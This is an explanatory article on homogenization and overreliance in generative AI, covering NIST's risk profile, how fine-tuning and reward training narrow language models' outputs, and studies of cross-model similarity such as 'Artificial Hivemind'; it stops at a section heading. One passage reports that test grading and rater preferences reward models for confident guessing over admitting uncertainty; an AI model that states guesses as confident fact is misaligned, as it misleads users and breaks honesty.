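# Homogenization and Overreliance in Generative AI: Evidence and Controls

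## What homogenization and overreliance are, and how they differ

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Homogenization is a loss of variety across a set of its outputs, or across the works that people make with its help. For example, a publisher might ask for a thousand stories and find that too many of them are nearly the same. Overreliance happens when a person accepts an output that is wrong or unfit for the task, or hands over a task that the system should not be doing. The two are often listed together as AI risks, and each can make the other worse. But homogenization is a problem with a collection of works, while overreliance is a mistake that a person makes about a single output or task.

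Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both problems stem from how these models produce text.

### How a language model produces text, true or false

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each prompt therefore gives a probability distribution over possible answers. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures this distribution as a tree in which each possible answer is one path from the root, and someone who reads a chatbot's reply sees only one of those paths.

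Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model mostly just continues text, so if someone types in a question, it may produce more questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers, then to produce answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known method) or that pass automatic checks.

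A model can predict text well and still produce false text. The generative AI volume of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". Most people call this error hallucination.

Some hallucinations follow from the statistics of training. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, such as a private person's birthday, whose truth nobody could work out from the training data. They proved that a base model whose probabilities are calibrated, in a sense suited to text generation, must invent such facts at some minimum rate, regardless of its architecture or the quality of its data. Despite the paper's broad title, the theorem mainly concerns facts that tend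 to appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause inventions about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the details of published books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. Yet invented references were among the most notorious errors of the early chatbots, so the theorem can't explain all hallucinations.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts much of the remaining blame on grading. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will get a model that guesses. Human raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental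 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, and preference training then rewards confidence whether or not the content justifies it. A chatbot's false answer can therefore sound as confident as a true one, which makes its tone a poor guide to its accuracy.

### Homogenization as a property of a set

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled responses from three models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". By default, the models kept comparing time to a river. A river is a perfectly good metaphor for time, so a person who asked only once would have no complaint and no way to see the repetition.

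Rios-Sialer describes diversity as, roughly, the average rarity of a group's members. One of many simple ways to calculate this is to score each output by the share of the set that is unlike it, then average the scores. If 95 of 100 metaphors are rivers and the other five are all different, each river scores 0.05, each of the other five scores 0.99, and the average is about 0.10. A hundred different metaphors would average 0.99. A set of one output scores zero however original that output is, so the score is meaningless for a single text.

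"Unlike" is hard to define, because two stories can share hardly a sentence and still have the same plot. Jain and colleagues ask whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different. Eleven annotators, given only that instruction, judged 105 pairs of answers, and about 90% of their labels matched. For creative writing the figure fell to 74%, which suggests that variety in fiction is harder to measure reliably.

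Whether sameness is a fault depends on the request. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight kinds. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one right answer, so variety in the answer is error, although variety in the method might teach a student something. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, and "Tell me a riddle" has no verifiable answer. A single request can also need both sameness and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drugs and dosages should never vary, but the answer should cover a wide range of treatments.

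Dhingra also treats hallucination as too much variation, which would make it the opposite failure to homogenization. The two aren't quite opposites, because a model can produce the same falsehood every time somebody asks, and NIST warns that overly homogenized outputs may themselves be incorrect.

Mode collapse and model collapse are easy to confuse. In mode collapse, a model concentrates on a few likely answers even though many others would be valid. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator (*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, 2026). Model collapse is the loss of rare content when developers repeatedly train models on text or images that other models produced.

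Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers depend on the same model or on closely similar ones. The concept comes from a separate line of research on shared algorithms in hiring and lending, and Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized it in 2021. The term is borrowed from farming, where land planted with a single crop can lose all of it to a single disease. These researchers were concerned with shared errors rather than dull prose. They worried that employers or lenders who share an algorithm also share its mistakes, so errors that would have been scattered occur together.

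### Overreliance as a property of a decision

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, follow earlier work in treating overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. To classify an act of reliance, an observer needs to know whether the model was right and what the person did with its answer.

| | The person follows the model | The person keeps to their own judgement |
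|---|---|---|
| The model is right | appropriate reliance | underreliance, if the person's own answer is wrong |
| The model is wrong | overreliance | appropriate reliance |

Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. They also cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, not knowing that a language model had made them up.

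Trust, overdependence and automation bias are easy to mistake for overreliance. Trust is a state of mind and does not always match behaviour. A tired employee, for example, may distrust a chatbot and still paste in its answer to save time. Overdependence is a long-run pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own thinking and learning, and it can grow even if every answer is right. Automation bias, people's excessive deference to automated systems, is one cause of overreliance, though many writers use the term for the behaviour itself. The International AI Safety Report does so, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

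Awkwardly, the definition in the table excludes someone who accepts an answer without reading it and happens to be right, but includes someone who checks carefully and still misses an error. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves use a different test when they count overreliance in 1,339 reported AI incidents, looking for people who relied on a system without adequate verification. Their test identifies careless conduct, whereas the table's definition identifies acceptance of wrong answers, which an experimenter who knows the right answers can count. Both are hard to apply to advice about a career or a marriage, where "right" has no agreed meaning and one can ask at most whether the advice suited the person.

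Research on overreliance predates chatbots. By the 1990s, automated systems did much of the routine work of flying an airliner, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected the people monitoring them. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied much of the vocabulary, defining misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. Two years later, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had an automated aid that was usually but not always right and others had none. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed it when it was wrong, even when other instruments gave the correct reading (errors of commission). Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

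Overreliance on a language model is normally an error of commission. A cockpit alarm is either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model's answer may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so the person often has to decide which parts to keep. This difference matters for measuring overreliance.

### How NIST defines the two risks

NIST published its generative AI profile, a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks, in July 2024. The profile lists twelve risks and puts homogenization and overreliance under separate headings. (Most of the document consists of suggested actions for organisations, all of them voluntary.)

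NIST's sixth risk, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", covers the amplification of historical and social biases, unequal performance across groups or languages, and "undesired homogeneity that skews system or model outputs". The word "undesired" allows for tasks in which everyone wants sameness. NIST pairs homogenization with bias because it regards the two as mutually reinforcing. But a reader who skims the heading could easily miss that homogenization counts even when it involves no bias, as with a thousand inoffensive, interchangeable slogans.

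The seventh risk, "Human-AI Configuration", covers ways in which people and AI systems work badly together. It includes overreliance, automation bias, emotional entanglement and the opposite failure, in which experts are needlessly averse to a system that would have helped them. Confabulation is a separate risk, second on the list. The lawyers' invented citations therefore fall under both risks, confabulation because the text was false and Human-AI Configuration because the lawyers filed it.

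NIST also connects the two headings, warning that automation bias can exacerbate the risk of homogenization, but it does not explain how. Most likely, people who defer to a model's draft do less of the editing that would restore some of the differences between writers.

NIST has not replaced the July 2024 profile, which is still the latest version listed on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. The parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is under revision, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction did not mention the profile, but the profile's entry with "Harmful Bias" in its title may still be reworded. NIST is also adopting the term "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 29, 2026, and its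 former AI programme now appears as the *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*.

### Four cases

Homogenization without overreliance: a thousand bakers in a thousand towns each ask a chatbot for a slogan. Each gets the same one, it is good, and each is right to use it. Nobody has made a mistake, and a thousand shops now have one slogan between them. (The towns matter. If the bakers were competitors on one street, a shared slogan would be a poor slogan, and no baker could tell that from their own screen.)

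The lawyers with the invented citations are an example of overreliance without homogenization. Their brief was faulty regardless of what other firms filed. If a hundred other law firms did the same and each received different invented citations, the citations would vary widely but still be worthless.

Homogenization and overreliance both occur when a thousand savers of different ages and incomes ask a model how to invest, it recommends the same risky fund to all of them, and they all buy it. The identical recommendation is a homogenization failure because good advice would have differed from person to person. Savers who will need the money next year are also overrelying on the model, because they follow advice that is wrong for them.

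If a thousand pupils ask an AI how many divisors 196 has and all write down its answer, "nine", this is neither homogenization nor overreliance. The answers should be identical, and the pupils are right to accept them. They may not have learned much, but that is a separate problem.

The two faults therefore have to be detected in different ways. Any of the lawyers could have caught the false citations by looking them up, but the repeated slogan was spread over a thousand conversations, so only the chatbot's operator or a researcher who sampled the chatbot many times could have noticed it. The remedies differ as well. A model that never stated a falsehood would have prevented the lawyers' false citations but would not have helped the bakers. More varied answers would have helped the bakers, but might only have given the lawyers a greater variety of made-up cases.

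## How training narrows a model's outputs

Post-training usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers that raters have compared, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to tasks such as math problems. The finished assistant's answers are usually much more alike than the base model's. Researchers disagree about which stage is responsible and how much of the similarity was already present in the base model.

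### Imitating examples

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller, more selective body of text. The method does not itself favor sameness, so a model that learns a varied set of answers well will give varied answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same prompt match (or, for computer programs, how similar they are) and divided the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do.

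Fine-tuning four small assistants on real people's answers to three large social surveys brought all four median ratios close to 1 when there was enough data. Three of the four had started between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the assistants started both below and above the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them toward it.

The variety of a model's outputs depends heavily on the example answers used to train it. Developers often use answers that another model wrote, and if those answers vary little, a model that copies them faithfully will also produce little variety.

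### The optimum of reward training

Researchers suspected early on that preference training narrows a model's outputs. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to variety when the model followed general instructions.

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly raters would score an answer. They then adjust the assistant to earn higher scores. An assistant that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible result has an exact form:

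p*(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is one complete answer to a given prompt, p_base(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and r(y) is its reward. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the total for all answers makes the probabilities sum to 1 and gives p*(y), the answer's probability under the perfectly trained model.

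*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. It starts with the average reward minus the penalty and adds the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating with respect to each answer's probability and setting the result to zero gives log p*(y) = log p_base(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the formula.

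So reward training reweights the starting model's distribution toward high-reward answers, strongly if β is small and weakly if β is large. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, but its optimum has the same form. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so preference training starts with whatever narrowing that stage caused.

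### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the reward itself favors common answers. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar, and that text which is easy to process strikes them as truer and better. If raters share this "typicality bias", the reward has two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y)

The first part, r_true(y), is how good the answer really is. The second uses the base model's log-probability as a gauge of how typical the text is, and α measures how strongly raters favor typical text. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.) Now put this reward into the formula above. Since exp((α/β) log p_base(y)) is just p_base(y) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes:

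p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

When α is positive, the power is greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The third joke is as good as the first, but its probability falls from 20% to about 5%.

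Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

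In four more preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These datasets are weaker evidence about what people prefer, because they have no separate correctness ratings to control for and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of them.

Some of the α measured on HelpSteer could reflect a preference for quality rather than for typical text. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity and organization, and clear writing may well be more typical.

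It is also hard to say how strong the sharpening is. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the α that belongs in the formula is a hundred times smaller, about 0.006. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, a long way from 3. The bias looks real, but these estimates don't show that it is large enough to account for most of the collapse. (The paper is better known for the prompting remedy in its title.)

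### Does reward training aim at a single answer?

Typicality bias is a flaw in the data. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective would cause trouble even with flawless data. They compare two answers, a and b, at the optimum:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p_base(a)/p_base(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability, because the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If the base model gives answers a and b equal probability and a's reward is higher by 0.01, the result depends on β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the base model. With β at 0.1, a ends up about 10% more likely than b. With β at 0.001, a low setting that GX-Chen and colleagues use as their example, a ends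 up about 22,000 times more likely. At that setting, a training run that settles on one answer has optimized its objective correctly.

If a and b earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a math problem usually do, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. The three jokes would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. So "designed to mode collapse" holds for common settings, such as a weak penalty, but not for all settings. With equal rewards, the optimum has a single peak only if the base model already strongly favored one good answer, and training won't make the others more likely relative to it. The two theories also complement each other, because typicality bias would create small differences in reward between equally good answers, and a low β would magnify them.

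Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about answers with equal rewards. They study how probabilities change during training that aims only to maximize average reward. An answer that the model happens to give slightly more often receives larger updates, so it becomes more common and its updates grow further. In their equations, the probabilities of two equally good answers diverge as long as both earn more than the average reward. If every answer earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change, so this feedback requires some worse answers and weakens as training eliminates them. The apparent conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues mostly disappears because they describe where training with a penalty ends up, while Sinha, Elango and Liu describe the path of training without one.

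Some expect reinforcement learning to narrow a model more than imitation does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general treatment of the method, argues instead that it can shift one cluster of a model's answers toward the target without changing the others, which would preserve the breadth of what the model already knew. Deciding between these predictions requires measuring real models at each stage of training.

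### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the diversity of outputs from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the training data and intermediate versions. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to short stories and contested questions of value. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and scored their variety in four ways. The main score was the average distance in meaning between answers, measured by embedding similarity.

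Three lines of models share the same base model. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and were fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct models answer directly and were fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and preference training and had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

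| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The model in the Instruct row started as the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%, so fine-tuning it on a second, broader set of examples brought some variety back. That fits what Skobelev and colleagues found with survey answers, although Karouzos and colleagues caution that some of the recovery may come simply from retraining a collapsed model.

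Preference training then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had so little left. The stage that causes the collapse may therefore differ between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes it to DPO, based on tests of a different model, Zephyr. Liu drew ten answers to each question and counted the questions on which all ten were essentially the same. The share was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But Tülu 3, also trained with DPO, reached only 0.5% on the same test, so the amount of narrowing evidently depends on the training recipe.

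Reinforcement learning alone seems to do little harm, since the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but these models are also much weaker assistants. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and an AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety much more. On the same math problems, the Instruct line lost 37% of the base model's variety in a single stage of it. The Olmo 3 developers used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe should apply. The small loss of variety in the RL-Zero models suggests that this feedback works slowly, at least over training runs of this length.

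The assistants lost variety mainly in their ideas rather than their wording. On a story-writing task, the variety of Think's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. The AI judge still preferred the stories from both Think and Instruct to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A reader can't see the loss of variety in a single story, but will notice it after reading sixteen from the same assistant.

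Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's outputs were less varied because it reasons before answering. When they made the models skip the reasoning, accuracy on the harder math and coding tasks fell by as much as 32%, but variety hardly changed on any task. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the models learned rather than from the reasoning step.

### How much of the lost variety was error

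Sixteen answers from a base model differ partly because many are wrong, and losing that variety does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers, and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If training reduced variety only by removing errors, the correct answers would be as varied as before.

The result depended heavily on the task. When the models had to follow checkable instructions about format, 83% of the loss in variety remained among the correct answers. In math, the figure was 57% to 64%. On two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety lost there had come from wrong answers. The programming figures may understate the loss among correct answers, because Think's correct programs were more alike in structure than the scores for meaning suggest.

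No such check exists for stories or contested questions about values. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics. Some of the lost variety may have been rambling or irrelevant text. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't determine which perspectives were lost.

The narrowing also weakens a common way to catch mistakes: asking several times and taking the most frequent answer. On the grade-school math problems, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think's answers were nearly all the same and it was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent answer made every model less accurate. Liu likewise found that one assistant gave essentially the same answer all ten times on 40% of the TruthfulQA questions,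 and some of those answers were wrong. People who repeat a question to check a chatbot's answer may get the same mistake again and take it as confirmation.

### Was the sameness there from the start?

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences a model acquired in pretraining. They gave 100 open-ended requests to four models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families at each stage of post-training. Many of the answers were close to paraphrases of one another right after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages increased this similarity only a little.

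That result alone is consistent with the theory that supervised fine-tuning creates the sameness. To test this, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they asked for metaphors on those five topics, the model still produced one metaphor clearly more often than any other for four of them.

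Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When they added the comparison the model already used most often, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When they added the model's sixth most common comparison, its share reached only 1% to 12%. An absurd comparison to food (time is a sandwich) had no effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model.

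Base models with no fine-tuning can also favor one metaphor when the text begins like an assistant's reply. After the words "Here is a metaphor about time", the Llama base model gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." placed in front, it compared time to a river in 87% of answers. The same opening led the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models to compare time to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers.

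How varied a base model's outputs are therefore depends on the text that comes first. This complicates the Olmo 3 figures, which measure lost variety against a baseline that might have been lower with a different prompt. It also leaves open where the model's favorite outputs come from. Pretraining text may by now include a good deal of chatbot writing, with phrases like "Sure! Happy to help", so some of what looks like a base model's own preference could be an imitation of earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, but they did not examine any model's pretraining data.

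Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found repetition in model-written stories that is hard to trace to ordinary pretraining text. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias", and more than half featured a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

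The words were more common in Olmo 3's post-training data. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, or 3,053 stories in all. Many of the other stories contained copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate, but have not tested, that training teaches models to avoid both, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as one of the few safe choices.

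Typicality bias alone can't explain the lighthouses if they were rare in the base model's stories. The bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which never changes their order, so the model's favorite among equally good answers should stay the same. But Fortier and colleagues found that the leading metaphor sometimes changed between the Llama base model and its assistant version, so either raters or the training examples must have favored the new leader for some other reason. The lighthouses are less of a problem for Fortier and colleagues than they first appear, because a word that is rare on the web can still be a base model's usual choice when the preceding text sounds like an assistant starting a story. Hamilton and Mimno did not ask a base model for stories, so it is unknown whether one would already favor the name Elias.

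The two studies that cover Olmo 3 also seem to disagree about preference training, which had a large effect on the Instruct line in one and a small effect in the other. The choice of prompts may explain this, because Fortier and colleagues, who found the small effect, used requests already known to produce similar answers. If answers are near-paraphrases after the first stage of training, preference training has little room to make them more alike.

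The Think line's narrowing is the hardest to blame on human raters, because the line lost most of its variety before preference training began. But the two models that wrote its examples had been through post-training of their own. Think may have inherited its narrowness from them, so raters could still be partly responsible, indirectly. Testing this would require fine-tuning copies of one base model on the same prompts, with human answers for some copies and answers from one, two or ten models for the others. Karouzos and colleagues call for direct tests of this kind.

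## How similar different models' answers are

An assistant that keeps comparing time to a river would be less of a problem if competing assistants used different metaphors, because users could switch. Researchers therefore measure both how much one model repeats itself and how closely different models' answers resemble each other. One can be high while the other is low. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, each repeats itself completely, but their answers have nothing in common. If two models both choose evenly from the same hundred metaphors, neither repeats itself much, but a user gains no variety by switching.

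### Scoring a set of answers

Say ten people each ask for a metaphor about time, and nine get a river while one gets a thief. The simplest similarity score is the share of people who get the most common answer, which is 90% here. Another is mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity across all pairs of answers. If a pair scores 1 when both answers make the same comparison and 0 otherwise, 36 of the 45 pairs score 1 and the mean is 0.80.

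The effective number of answers is the number of different, equally common answers that would be as varied as the actual set. It equals exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each distinct answer's share of the set, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over all distinct answers. For example, if nine of ten answers are "river" and one is "thief", the effective number is about 1.4.

| Ten answers | Commonest answer | Mean similarity | Effective number |
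|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rivers, one thief | 90% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Five rivers, five thieves | 50% | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Five rivers, five other metaphors | 50% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Ten different metaphors | 10% | 0 | 10 |

Rivers make up half of both middle sets, although one set contains two metaphors and the other six. Mean similarity has a different weakness, which is that it barely separates a varied set from a very varied one. It is 0.5 in a large set split evenly between two metaphors, 0.25 with four and 0.125 with eight. Each doubling of the number of metaphors therefore changes mean similarity by less, while the effective number doubles every time.

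Real answers are rarely identical or completely different, so most researchers use embedding similarity. It is close to 1 for two texts that mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. Many studies report the distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) extended the effective number to graded similarities. They put the similarity of every pair into a square table, divide each entry by the number of answers, and use the table's eigenvalues in place of the shares p. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize how much the rows of a table overlap, and here they add up to 1, as shares do. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, so they count as about 1.5 answers.

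Scores conflict partly because "variety" covers several things. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish between the number of kinds of item in a set, how evenly the items are spread over those kinds, and how different the kinds are. They tested 21 embedding-based scores on sets of 10,000 items in which only one of these properties changed at a time. Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used score, but several others did better on all three properties. Nearly all the embedding figures in the debate over model similarity are pairwise means.

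No single score shows which answers are missing, so in *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted how often models mentioned each of 48 topics when asked for solutions to climate change.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" figures

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from a log of real chatbot conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. For 79% of the pairs of model and request, that model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

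The sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness, but at each step the software ignored the least likely tokens, those in the bottom 10% of probability, which removes some variety. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tried min-p, a sampling method designed to produce more varied text. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8.

Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though they come from one company and presumably share much of their training.

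For each request, Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers and picked the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If each model answered in its own distinct way, they would all have come from one.

The 25 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

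### How similar should two answers to one request be?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two ordinary answers to the same request are. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. But most of those pairs answered different requests, so they would have little in common regardless of who wrote them. For example, a blurb for an invented religion shares little with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

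Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They obtained the original answers of 43 of the models and looked for pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings and, separately, had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the idea in each of 100 answers to 15 requests. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs from different groups and 0.70 for pairs with different labels.

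So two answers can have a similarity of 0.7 just because they are both in English, on the same subject and in a chatbot's usual tone. Of the pairs with different ideas, 32% scored above 0.8 by the first method and 20% by the second. Among all the same-request pairs in the min-p test, 61.2% scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times as high. Models therefore do converge on ideas, but much less than the contrast between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

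The true excess could be larger or smaller than that. Schaeffer and colleagues measured their floor of 0.7 on answers written by models. If models share a style that people don't, part of the floor is homogenization, and the excess is larger. But people may also repeat each other, which would make the excess smaller. "Time is a river" goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and human writers might produce it nearly as often as models do. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but left them out because they suspected that a chatbot had written most of them.

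The count of eight models also lacks a point of comparison, because nobody has worked out what it would be for 25 diverse writers answering the same request. If nothing in an answer depended on which model wrote it, 50 random answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the one model expected if every model were distinctive.

The evidence for two clusters of metaphors is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 50 metaphors each about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and only 13.6% to a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were each more common than weavers, and many other comparisons were rarer. (The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors.) In the answers from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. The famous map was based on 25 models, not these 43, so weavers may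 have been more common in its data. But two-dimensional maps of this kind lose much of the variation in the embeddings, keeping only 25% to 41% of it in Schaeffer and colleagues' data.

If anything, this correction makes the time metaphors look more homogeneous. The 617 answers that used a single metaphor had an effective number of 1.86, compared with 2 for two equal clusters. The tail of rare metaphors matters mostly for remedies, since a better prompt might bring out metaphors that models already produce. Time was also a favorable example for the original argument, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the other 11 topics, which included love, food and the internet.

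Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026 and accepted part of the criticism. They now call the random pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline", and the map's caption now refers to two prominent regions in the projection. The main similarity figures are unchanged, and the paper still doesn't compare them with human answers.

### Comparisons with people

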